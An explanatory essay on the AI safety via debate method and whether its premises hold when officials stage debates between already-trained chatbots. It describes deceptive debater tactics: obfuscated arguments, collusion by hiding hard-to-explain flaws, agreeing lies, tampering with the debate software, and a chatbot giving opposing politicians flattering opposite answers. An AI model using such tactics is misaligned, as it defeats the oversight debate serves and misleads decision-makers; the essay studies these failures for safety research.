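# Which assumptions of the AI safety via debate argument depend on debate training

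## Debate as a way to train AI and debate as a way to consult it

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems. Two systems argue about a question, a human judge decides which won, and a training algorithm adjusts them to make them better at winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise systems that know far more than they do. They hoped that a system that had to win arguments against an equally capable opponent would learn to tell the truth, because lying would lose it the debate.

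Debate also appeals to people who want to consult AI systems rather than train them. A parliament or ministry with access to several commercial chatbots could ask two of them to argue about a policy, and read the exchange before deciding. Debate training changes a model's weights by rewarding it for winning debates before a judge. A consultation also produces a transcript and a verdict, but the verdict doesn't change the models. Irving and colleagues argued for the training method, so how much of their argument applies to the parliament's consultation depends on which of its premises require training.

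### The problem that debate addresses

How people can teach a machine depends on how hard the task is for people. If they can do the task themselves, they can demonstrate it, for example by labelling photographs or steering a robotic gripper towards a block. If they can't do it, they may still be able to judge the result. Irving and colleagues mention a simulated robot doing a backflip, which no human could control, though a spectator can tell a good backflip from a bad one. For some tasks, people can do neither. A hundred-page answer about the effects of a monetary policy, for instance, may contain a flaw too subtle for its reader to find. A second AI system could look for flaws, but the reader would then have to judge whether an alleged flaw is real, which may be just as hard. If a third system criticised that criticism, the reader would have to judge the new criticism too.

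Irving and colleagues treat debate as the natural limit of that series. Two systems keep answering each other until they have narrowed their disagreement to a point the person can settle. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language announcement with the same title as the paper, compares the two systems to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

### The rules of the game

The simplest version has five steps:

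1. Both debaters see the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may coincide.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The payoff is zero-sum, and each debater tries to make its own victory as probable as possible.

A debater is any AI system that argues in a debate, and the judge is the person or weaker model that reads the debate and picks the winner. The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debate is zero-sum, which means that whatever one debater gains, the other loses. If the judge picks one debater with probability *p*, the other wins with probability 1 − *p*. With a win scored as +1 and a loss as −1, the two scores always add up to zero.

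Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with him. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. A debater that abandons its answer loses. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, Bob should win, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. Irving and colleagues concede that this rule would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk. They accept it because they care about the end of training, when both debaters already use the best arguments available.

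The transcript holds very little of what one could say about Alaska and Bali. It follows one line through an enormous tree of possible points and counterpoints, and that line is informative only if strong debaters chose it. The board game Go works the same way. A novice cannot assess a professional's opening move but can count the score at the end, and if both players were strong, the score is evidence about the opening. (A theorem in the paper gives this intuition an exact form for idealised debaters.)

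### What the verdict does in training

A modern AI system's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something and receives a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In debate training, the judge's verdict determines the reward. The model argues against copies of itself, which is called self-play, so its opponents improve as fast as it does. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, learned this way, and Irving and colleagues describe it as their debate model with the rules of Go in place of the human judge.

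Each verdict changes the debaters' weights only slightly, so training takes more debates than people have time to judge. Irving and colleagues therefore suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. An occasional wrong verdict does limited damage because later verdicts counteract it. Systematic errors are more serious because the debaters can learn to exploit them.

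The debates can stop once training is over. Irving and colleagues write, "At test time it suffices to stop after step 2", where test time is when somebody uses the finished system. The user asks a question and receives an answer, with no opponent or judge involved. Similarly, a system that acts in the world, such as a robot, needs a debate for each action during training but acts without debate afterwards. They say a system might simulate a debate with itself at test time to strengthen its answer, but they treat this as an extra.

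On this account, the model's answer should be good even without a debate, because training has taught it to avoid bad answers. In the holiday game, Alice can count on winning only if she opens with the best destination, since otherwise Bob will name a better one. A model that loses often enough with second-rate answers learns to stop giving them, and its weights retain what it learned from the debates. This is why Irving and colleagues call alignment, the work of making a system pursue what people want from it, "a training-time problem", and why OpenAI describes debate as "a way to get a training signal for complex goals". The point is easy to miss because "getting AIs to debate" can also mean having two chatbots argue, which anyone can do without training either model.

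### A committee, two assistants and a flood barrier

Suppose a legislative committee with no hydrologists among its members has to decide whether to fund a flood barrier across an estuary. Its staff ask AI assistants from two vendors, A and B. Assistant A recommends the barrier and assistant B recommends against it. The staff show each assistant the other's reply and ask for a rebuttal, repeat this for three rounds, and give the transcript to the members, who decide which assistant made the better case. This is a staged debate, which officials run between AI systems that are already trained, to get advice, and whose outcome changes no model's weights.

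The committee's staged debate has all the visible parts of the 2018 game, from the question to the verdict. With a system that a developer had trained by debate, the committee would not need to see any of them. It would put its question to one assistant and read one recommendation, and any confidence in that recommendation would rest on the many earlier debates, mostly about other matters, that had shaped the assistant. In the staged debate, the members use the transcript itself, which they read, weigh and perhaps quote in their report. If they side with B because it wrote more fluently about sediment, both assistants will still argue the same way in the next debate, because no algorithm uses the verdict to train them.

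The committee also judges only once, so a mistaken verdict can't average out as it would over thousands of training debates. That one verdict may determine whether the town behind the estuary floods.

The debaters also differ. In self-play, both sides come from the same model, which is trained only to win. A and B come from two companies that trained them to be helpful, to earn users' approval or to serve the company's own aims. Either company might also have used debate training, but the committee would have to ask. The 2018 rules also let each debater choose its answer. If A and B both favour the barrier, the staff can't hold a debate unless they order one of them to oppose it, and that assistant then no longer chooses its answer.

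### What officials do with AI advisers now

The philosopher Petr Špecián makes the most direct proposal for staged debates in a legislature. In *Machine Advisors* (2024), he asks whether language models could replace human experts as advisers to an assembly of several hundred representatives. The models would advise the assembly but take no part in its deliberation or vote. He worries less about invented facts than about a model that misleads representatives by choosing which true statements to make, and so slips its makers' values into their decision. As a remedy, he suggests a debate between models, which could help representatives judge the strength of competing expert arguments, and he cites Irving and colleagues in support.

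Špecián thinks debate does not go far enough. Advice also involves framing a problem and deciding what matters most, and he finds debate too close to an "accuracy only" view of what experts are for. He would add dissenting opinions, an idea he borrows from Pamuk's work on expertise in democracies. Officials could obtain them by prompting models to attack a position, argue the other side and state a dissent. A single model could criticise its own arguments, though he expects more from having different models argue against each other. An interface might eventually send each query to several models and summarise the majority view and the dissent. His proposal is conceptual, and he says experiments must follow.

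Špecián cites Irving and colleagues, who proposed a way to train debaters, but he draws on their work for a way to question advisers. He suggests special training for machine advisers, on material such as legislative records and writings about deliberative democracy, but he does not suggest rewarding them for winning debates. The adversarial part of his scheme consists of prompts to models that have already been trained, as in the flood-barrier debate.

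Some institutions already have the tools to consult AI through debate. In July 2026, the European Parliament was testing EPGenAI Hub, a platform with models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI*. About 2,100 people, roughly a fifth of the staff, were using AI every day. In November, Stanciuc (2026) described the platform as still under construction in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*. The European Commission (2024) had earlier announced its own tool, GPT@EC, which also gives staff several language models.

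One official may soon have rival vendors' models side by side on one screen. But users of the Parliament's platform choose a model based on how sensitive their task is, and the Commission also matches models to tasks and sensitivity levels. Neither institution describes asking one model to rebut another's answer. The political mood is also wary. Metsola, the Parliament's president, told members that drafting an amendment with AI cannot replace a real debate with colleagues. Stanciuc also reports that a member got wrong legal advice from an AI tool, and the Parliament's lawyers needed two days to prove it wrong. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that members voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution stating that AI should not replace human political responsibility.

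National governments show a similar pattern, with one official consulting one chatbot. The fullest account is *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation based in Germany and Switzerland. Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, told Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, Claude in particular. He gives the chatbot loose thoughts, asks for structure and two or three more ideas, reflects, and repeats the process four or five times. However, in response to a freedom of information request from AlgorithmWatch, his ministry said that he had used no chatbots as minister. In Britain, the magazine New Scientist obtained seven ChatGPT prompts written by Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, including one asking why small businesses are slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later, broader information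 requests as "vexatious".

AlgorithmWatch also tested prompts like those an official might write. In one test, a chatbot had to help two politicians' offices prepare for a hearing on AI regulation and tell each which position the evidence supported better. It told a Social Democrat's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and a Christian Democrat's office the opposite, both times with medium confidence. The two emails differed in the worries they expressed as well as in the names, so it is unclear which difference reversed the answer, and AlgorithmWatch says that other pairs of prompts produced no such reversal. Still, a committee that consults a single assistant has reason to want a second opinion.

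The advice officials get on this is mostly to compare answers. In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, guidelines published by AlgorithmWatch in 2026, Helming and Marsh ask for a named person who answers for each use of a chatbot, a short record of what that person accepted or challenged, and a colleague who checks the record. Their example is a fictional group of transport officials preparing a brief on traffic congestion. One official suggests putting the same claims to several chatbots to see whether the answers differ. The group also plans to have its shortlist criticised from the standpoint of small business owners and of commuters. This brings in some opposition, but the chatbots don't reply to each other and nobody picks a winner.

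Some people are interested in letting the systems answer each other. The University of Birmingham's *Agents Who Argue* describes a July 2025 workshop where researchers, technologists and public sector practitioners discussed systems of several language models that negotiate or debate, each representing a viewpoint or a stakeholder. Participants proposed ideas including simulation tools and ways of mapping stakeholders in political systems, but the university does not report any public body using them.

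There appears to be no documented case of officials staging a debate between rival AI systems. This is weak evidence that none has taken place, because governments disclose little about how their staff use chatbots. A committee clerk could already run the flood-barrier debate without leaving a public record.

### The four premises

Irving and colleagues' case for expecting honesty from debate rests on four premises. First, the reward is zero-sum, so the debaters have no outcome that they both prefer. Second, both debaters play optimally, each making the best available move at every turn, given the judge. Third, honest positions are easier to defend than dishonest ones. The paper's central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Fourth, debate training has shaped the debaters, so they pursue in an argument what it rewarded.

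## The debate theorem and the premises it rests on

The premise of optimal play comes from Theorem 1 in the 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues. The theorem covers yes-or-no problems in a class called PSPACE, some of which appear far too hard for a judge to solve alone. For each problem, there is a fast but limited judge for which a debate of reasonable length ends with the right answer if both debaters play optimally. "Fast" and "reasonable length" have exact definitions, and the proof from them is short.

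### P, NP and PSPACE

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work grows as the question gets longer. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. If the question doubles in length, a cubic algorithm does about eight times the work. An exponential algorithm might double its work with each added character, which makes even questions of moderate length impractical to answer.

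P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer, such as whether a number is prime. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" answer has a proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, although finding the proof may be much harder. For example, a school might search for weeks for an exam timetable without clashes, but anyone can check a finished timetable quickly.

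PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Irving and colleagues give the example of perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns. Checking every possible game would take exponentially many steps, but the algorithm can reuse the same memory for each game. PSPACE contains both P and NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger, though nobody has proved it.

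### From a question to a debate

For the theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, that reads a text and outputs 1 for true or 0 for false. If H reads only the question *q*, the answer is H(*q*), and H can settle only problems in P.

Now let Alice make one statement, *x*, to persuade the judge to say yes. The answer is yes if "there is an *x* such that H(*q*, *x*) = 1". Questions of this form make up the class NP, with *x* as the proof. In the school's case, Alice shows a timetable and H checks it for clashes.

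Bob can then reply with a statement, *y*, to persuade the judge to say no. Alice now needs a statement that persuades the judge to say yes whatever Bob replies, so the formula becomes "there is an *x* such that for all *y*, H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1". In the holiday debate, *x* would be a destination, *y* any alternative, and H a judge who can compare two destinations.

Each further statement adds another "there is" for Alice or "for all" for Bob. With a fixed number of statements, debate reaches a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with P and NP. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE.

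The proof relies on the textbook result that every problem in PSPACE has a formula of this alternating kind, with some polynomial-time H at the end. Alice picks the "there is" statements and Bob picks the "for all" statements. If the formula is true, Alice can keep it true at every turn whatever Bob does, so H outputs 1. If it is false, Bob can likewise keep it false. So when both play optimally, Alice wins exactly when the right answer is yes. The judge only has to run H once, on the statements the debaters chose.

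The judge doesn't even have to read that whole line. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which Alice writes out an entire computation, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with about a million elementary operations, the judge reads at most 23 bits. The judge can read so little because Bob searches the computation for errors, and the proof assumes he has unlimited computing power to do it.

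### Counting the primes up to 16

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with counting primes. In a small version of the problem, Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can add and can test one number for primality, but doesn't want to test all 16.

The judge asks Alice how many primes lie in each half of the range. Her two answers must add up to seven, so at least one of them is false. Bob names a half whose count he says is false, and Alice has to divide that half in turn.

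| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | Her claims for the two halves | True counts | Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 primes | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 primes | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 primes | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 prime | 15 is prime, 16 is not | neither is prime | 15 |

After four choices by Bob, Alice is committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses. Wherever she had put the extra prime, Bob would have reached it by always choosing a half with a false count. Her best opening is therefore the true count. For the primes up to about a million, the same debate takes only 20 rounds, and the judge still checks only one number.

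The example also shows how much the outcome depends on Bob's ability to find the lie. Suppose Alice puts her lie in only one half each round, and Bob names the half containing it with probability *p*, independently each round. If he ever names the other half, she can be honest from then on, and the judge's final check will support her. Bob must be right four times in a row, so he catches the lie with probability *p*⁴. This is about 0.66 at *p* = 0.9 and about 0.41 at *p* = 0.8, where Alice's lie succeeds more often than not.

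Bob's mistakes matter more in longer debates. Over 20 rounds, he catches about 12 per cent of lies if he is right 90 per cent of the time, and about 82 per cent if he is right 99 per cent of the time. These figures assume that his mistakes are independent, which is a simplification. If they clustered on particular questions, he would catch more lies overall, but he would miss the same ones every time, so repeating the debate wouldn't help.

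### What training is supposed to provide

The theorem and its proof don't mention training. The theorem describes what happens when perfect players play a certain game, regardless of how they became perfect. Irving and colleagues connect the theorem to training by saying, "We can approximate optimal play by training ML systems via self play". They call the complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

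The theorem can therefore apply to a staged debate even if nobody trained the debaters to debate. It would apply to the flood-barrier debate if the assistants happened to argue optimally before a suitable judge, but the committee needs some reason to think that they do. Debate training is meant to make debaters argue optimally, but the suitable judge has to come from elsewhere.

| Premise | In the primes debate | What supplies it in debate training |
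|---|---|---|
| Each debater pursues the win | Bob attacks Alice's count because he gains if she loses | The reward |
| Play is close to optimal | Bob names a false half every time | Practice against an improving opponent |
| The debaters are equally strong | Bob can count primes as well as Alice can | Self-play, in which both sides share the same weights |
| The judge is competent | The judge adds correctly and recognises a prime | Nothing: developers have to find or prepare good judges |
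| The question breaks into checkable steps | A count is the sum of two smaller counts | Nothing: this depends on the question |
| Nobody can fake the evidence | Anyone can test whether 15 is prime | Nothing: this depends on what the judge can inspect |

The theorem assumes optimal play and does not cover players who are merely good. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters close to optimal will also be honest, missing some arguments but not trying to mislead, though they call this hope "far from a solid argument". Whether training gets debaters close enough to optimal is a separate question that experiments would have to answer.

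A difference in strength matters because a much stronger Alice may be able to lie in ways that Bob can't refute. Self-play removes most of this difference, though one debater still has to speak first. Irving and colleagues suggest having both speak at once, or holding two debates with the order reversed. A committee can easily use either remedy, but its debaters won't share weights if it wants advice from two different vendors.

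The judge is a bigger difficulty. The theorem assumes a judge, H, who is chosen to suit the problem and never makes a mistake, which a real committee can't guarantee. Irving and colleagues argue that once the judge is competent enough, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do, but they don't know whether people are that competent. They worry about belief bias, people's tendency to assess an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may have no reply that works. Training can't help him, because it rewards whatever the judge accepts.

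A judge may not need to understand the whole argument. Irving and colleagues imagine debaters narrowing a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long to a single inference. A judge who has never studied the subject might still see that the conclusion follows from statements both sides accept, just as one can follow "all gleeps are blue" without knowing what a gleep is. They expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and they ask whether a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical.

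Some questions are also harder to divide than a count of primes. Many judgements combine several kinds of evidence, while a debate follows only one line of argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater could summarise all the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. This works well when the parts combine in a way as simple as addition, but they are unsure whether it works in general.

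Random processes cause a problem that would affect the flood barrier. Suppose Alice presents a simulation of 50 years of storm surges. She could choose the random element in each year's weather so that every year is plausible on its own but the 50 years together are extremely unlikely. Bob could challenge any year without exposing her. Irving and colleagues identify this weakness in their method for checking simulations and leave open how to repair it.

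"AI safety via debate" says that debate works only if the evidence debaters reveal "cannot be a lie". Two people can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. In the paper's image experiment, debaters could reveal real pixels but couldn't invent them. The committee's equivalent would be the tide-gauge records. If assistant A quotes a reading and B denies it, members who can't look it up are choosing between two assertions.

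Debate also requires one debater to be right, which is easy to overlook because the theorem is about yes-or-no questions, where this always holds. If Alice says there are seven primes and Bob denies it, one of them must be right. But if Bob instead says there are eight, both could be wrong, and then a verdict for either would be false. Similarly, if one assistant recommends a barrier and another a dredging programme, both may be recommending a waste of money. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) list the truthfulness of one debater among debate's assumptions, along with proper incentives and equal abilities, and say that these may not be realistic. They find truthfulness the most worrying of the three, since it depends on debaters having a reason to be honest.

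### The hopes that go beyond the theorem

Irving and colleagues recognize that the theorem doesn't cover people judging arguments in ordinary language. Human verdicts aren't defined by a formula, so there is no proof that the honest side has a winning reply. Instead of a proof, the argument relies on the central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

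If the central claim is true, they hope three other things are true as well. First, debaters are honest at every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing only its own. Each would tell the truth as convincingly as possible and look for details the other had missed. Second, gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights, can find something close to such an equilibrium and stay there. Third, debaters trained this way are about as capable as systems trained without safety measures, so developers have no reason to avoid the method.

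Even if training reaches an equilibrium, it may not stay there. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, stop encountering lies, and forget how to expose them, until one starts lying again and wins. Self-play has worked in games such as Go, but they knew of no theoretical guarantee that it settles on optimal play.

These hopes depend on training to different degrees. The central claim is about arguments and judges, and it could be true of a staged debate whether or not the debaters were trained to debate. Honest equilibria matter to an official only if the debaters have reached one. Two assistants that have never played the game have had no chance to reach its equilibrium, and even if gradient descent could have taken them there, that doesn't help the committee.

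### When neither debater can find the flaw

The theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. Because real debaters don't, a liar can exploit what researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem with another question about primes. The number in question is very large and is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly find out that it isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time.

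Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range but can't tell which, so his *p* is no better than chance. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, but she doesn't need to, because the judge will most likely check a range where her claim is true, and she will win. Later researchers have tried to find rules that prevent this, and each set of rules places different requirements on the debaters and the question.

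In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to a step, and human raters judge only that step. The honest debater can now win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

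Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. If Alice leaves out a study as flawed, she must state how likely a human rater is to agree, say three in four. If Bob objects, raters judge the question, and Alice wins if roughly three-quarters of them side with her. This approach requires a complete argument that people could check if they had the time, and debaters who can predict human judgements very accurately. The paper leaves open what happens when the raters are wrong about some kinds of question.

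The 2023 paper also departs from the original plan for using a finished system. Irving and colleagues would stop after the answer, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still run the debate, without human judges, and trust Alice's answer if Bob found no flaw. This resembles a staged debate, except that Alice and Bob have already trained against each other to win the same game. Bob's failure to find a flaw is informative because training rewarded him for finding them. The committee learns much less when an assistant trained to be agreeable raises no objection.

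### Making the liar find the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, the subject of the 2025 paper, shifts the burden of finding an error to the prover. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true and doesn't have to say which is false. Alice then picks one where she thinks his estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She gains only if she gets the direction right, and the debate continues on the claim she picked.

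Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, and she gains little because Bob's estimate for it is off by only ten percentage points. Under the earlier rules she won when nobody could find the flaw, but now she has to find a flaw in Bob's estimates that her own obfuscation has hidden from her too.

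An honest Alice has a harder task than before because Bob can express doubt about everything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require her argument to be stable, so that small errors in the smaller claims can't overturn the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, there is still a majority after a few turn out to be flawed. If Alice has only an unstable argument, such as a mathematical proof that a single false step would invalidate, the protocol rejects it even if it is correct.

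The guarantee takes the form of a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses the best reply. For each of Alice's strategies, there is a Bob who can keep her honest using only moderately more computing power than she does, but he must be fitted to that strategy. Training the two together could produce him. If a committee instead pairs assistants from different vendors, there is no reason to expect the one in Bob's role to be the right opponent for the one in Alice's.

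In the July 2026 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues correct an earlier preprint's definition of stability, which they say made the main theorem wrong.

### A protocol in which honesty is always the best strategy

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes simpler rules for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims and states whether each is true. The answers are combined by a rule agreed beforehand, such as a majority vote. If Bob shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one of her smaller claims at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and she has to break up that claim in turn. A human judge checks the last claim reached.

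Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the published papers support a modelling assumption, and the agreed rule is to follow the majority. If she is wrong that a majority support it, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as supportive. Bob picks one of the papers she counted at random, so he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a mistake. If she had claimed only 50 supportive papers out of 99, a single mistake could overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

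Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, measures this difference. It is 4 for the two-thirds majority and 50 for the bare majority. Formally, ρ is defined by an optimisation problem in which errors are spread as thinly as possible over the smaller claims while still overturning the conclusion. The dual of this problem gives the probabilities with which Bob picks a smaller claim. If Alice's current claim is false, Bob's pick is also false with probability at least 1/ρ.

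If the argument has *d* levels, Bob must pick a false claim *d* times in a row to expose a false answer. A false answer therefore loses with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ. In the primes debate, one false half is enough to make the total false, so ρ is 2. With *d* equal to 4, the guaranteed probability is 1/16, which Bob can achieve by tossing a coin at each level. This is much lower than the 0.66 he would get by choosing correctly nine times in ten, but it requires no knowledge of primes.

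Under these rules, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other debater does. Li and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument always wins, and that a false answer faces at least the stated risk in every debate, however she defends it. Bob's strategy doesn't depend on Alice's, so it doesn't have to be fitted to hers.

Under these rules, Bob no longer needs to be as strong as Alice, and he hardly needs to want to win. He solves an optimisation problem and draws at random, which an ordinary computer program could do. The bound on false answers holds whatever Alice wants. Her motives still matter for true answers, because if she doesn't care about winning, she may defend a true answer badly and lose. An official could in principle use such rules with a system that nobody had trained to debate.

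However, the official would have to supply what the rules assume. The question must break into smaller ones, with a combining rule that gives the right answer when the smaller answers are right. Deciding that a majority of hydrological studies should settle the case for a barrier is already a large part of the committee's job. The judge of the smallest questions must also be reliable, because the proof treats human judgement as the truth.

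Chen and colleagues go further and remove Bob, the second debater. The judge can instead question a single system and spot-check its answers, provided the conclusion would survive errors in a small share of the human judgements behind it. Their method also needs an exact description of the computation in advance, which is rarely available for policy advice.

### Right on most questions, or right on this one

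The newer protocols also differ in what their guarantees cover. The prover-estimator protocol guarantees that if Alice can support her answers with stable arguments on nearly all the questions in some collection, then at equilibrium she answers most of the collection correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge's payoffs push the debaters towards correct answers, but say they don't prove that the judge can always tell who is right.

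Requiring each condition to hold on nearly all questions is demanding. With ρ at 4 and three levels of argument, a guarantee that 95 per cent of answers are correct requires each condition to fail on no more than about four questions in 100,000. Because the guarantee is about the whole collection, it also doesn't identify which questions the model gets wrong.

A guarantee of this kind is enough for training because reward accumulates over many debates, so a lie doesn't have to lose every time to be a bad strategy. For example, the rules of Li and colleagues guarantee only a one-in-64 chance that a false answer loses when ρ is 4 and the argument has three levels. At that rate, over 64,000 debates, a model that always lied would lose about 1,000 that it could have won by being honest, and training would gradually make it more honest. A developer can also check Alice's average payoff to see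 whether training has worked.

The committee judges only once, and a false answer may have a 63 in 64 chance of winning that debate. Knowing that a method is right on 95 per cent of some collection of questions doesn't help either, unless the members have reason to think that their question about the estuary is typical of the collection.

The guarantee from Li and colleagues suits the committee better because it applies to each question separately. It is still probabilistic, so officials would have to repeat the debate to benefit from it. If each debate has a one in 64 chance of catching a false answer, they would need about 190 debates for a 95 per cent chance of catching it. An honest Alice always wins under these rules, so a single loss would be enough to reject her answer, or at least her argument for it, while a single win would be very weak evidence that she is right. Li and colleagues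 also prove that no other protocol can do fundamentally better on such problems if it can only use human judgements, without access to how people reach them.

The 2023 protocol has a similar limit when human judgements vary. Its proof shows that the honest side has at least a 60 per cent chance of winning each debate. Repeating the debate about 100 times and taking the majority result would raise that to about 98 per cent.

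In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe to use. The training would limit the share of wrong outputs if it reached an equilibrium, human judgements were good enough, and the debaters hadn't held back strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong case this way.

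Even if the case succeeded, Buhl and colleagues would rely on it only where a few mistakes can do little damage. Their example is a system that does AI research inside a company, on questions that don't involve value judgements. Its developers would keep debating its outputs and retraining it while it worked, so that its error rate couldn't drift upwards. Because a finished research paper matters more than a single step, they would hold several debates on it and use it only if it survived all of them. They say the argument breaks down where a few errors can cause great harm. A decision on the flood barrier is one such case, and it also involves value judgements, such as how much money a town's safety is worth.

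## Zero-sum reward: who gains when one system exposes the other

In the primes debate, Bob attacks Alice's count because he gains whatever she loses. The committee's staff could set the same rule for the flood barrier debate by telling both assistants that the members will name one winner, and that the best way to win is to expose the other side's mistakes. But naming a winner doesn't reward a finished model. If the members name B, its weights stay the same, and the company that made it may never hear about the debate.

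In debate training, the announced payoff is also the reward that shapes the assistant. In a staged debate the two can be very different, because officials announce the payoff in a prompt, while the assistant was shaped by whatever its developer rewarded during training, perhaps months earlier. The announcement may still have some effect. Developers train assistants to follow instructions, so an assistant told to win may argue hard. But its opposition to the other assistant then depends on a prompt, and the other behavior its developer rewarded may outweigh that prompt.

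### Why the debaters must have nothing to gain together

Vojtěch Kovařík, a researcher in game theory and AI safety, argues that debate can check an AI system's answers only if the rewards are fully adversarial. In his version, a person rewards an AI system for answers that look good, but a second copy gets the reward instead if it points out a flaw that the person accepts. This protects the person only to the extent that the second copy has an incentive to make the first one fail.

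Some changes that would improve a discussion between people can therefore make a debate between AI systems worse. Kovařík mentions such changes as penalising both debaters when a debate is inconclusive, and rewarding both when each proposes a good solution.

His example is a debater that notices a fatal flaw in its opponent's proposal, but one that is hard to explain. Say the two debaters are level, so each has a 0.5 chance of winning. Pointing out the flaw adds 5 percentage points to the debater's chance, but there is also a 10 per cent risk that the explanation confuses the judge and the debate ends without a result. The value of speaking up depends on what happens then:

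- If confusion counts as a draw, worth half a win, speaking up is worth 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545.
- If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, speaking up is worth 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.495.

Staying silent is worth 0.5 under either rule, so the debater should mention the flaw under the first and hide it under the second.

The opponent's payoff shows where the difference comes from. Under the draw rule, the opponent gets 0.455 if the flaw comes out, and the two payoffs still add up to 1. Under the other rule, it gets 0.405, and the payoffs add up to only 0.9. The debaters can avoid this joint loss of 0.1 by leaving the flaw alone, and they don't need to communicate to do so. A debater would gain by speaking up under this rule only if the flaw raised its chance above about 0.556, or if the risk of confusion fell below about 9 per cent. The flaws most likely to stay hidden are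 therefore the ones that are hard to explain, which are also the ones that a committee without hydrologists most needs explained.

A committee chair could easily introduce the second rule by accident, by telling the staff that the members will ignore both assistants if the exchange becomes muddled. To the extent that the assistants respond to announced payoffs, this discourages them from raising difficult objections.

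Irving and colleagues also warn against rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest. They admit that one might want to do this, because training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive. But nobody has a definition of honesty that the judge could apply in advance, so the judge would have to reward whatever sounded honest, and two debaters could earn that reward by telling lies that agree with each other. They also mention a more extreme possibility, in which a debater breaks into the software that runs the debate and changes it so that both sides win forever.

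The judge in a zero-sum debate can score the debaters by degree instead of only naming a winner. With only a winner and a loser, losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little, so a debater that is behind has a reason to gamble on a misleading argument. Go players who are behind may start reckless fights for the same reason. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could give Alice any score from −1 to 1 and give Bob the negative of that score. Reckless moves then lower a debater's score on average, and each debater still gains exactly what the other loses.

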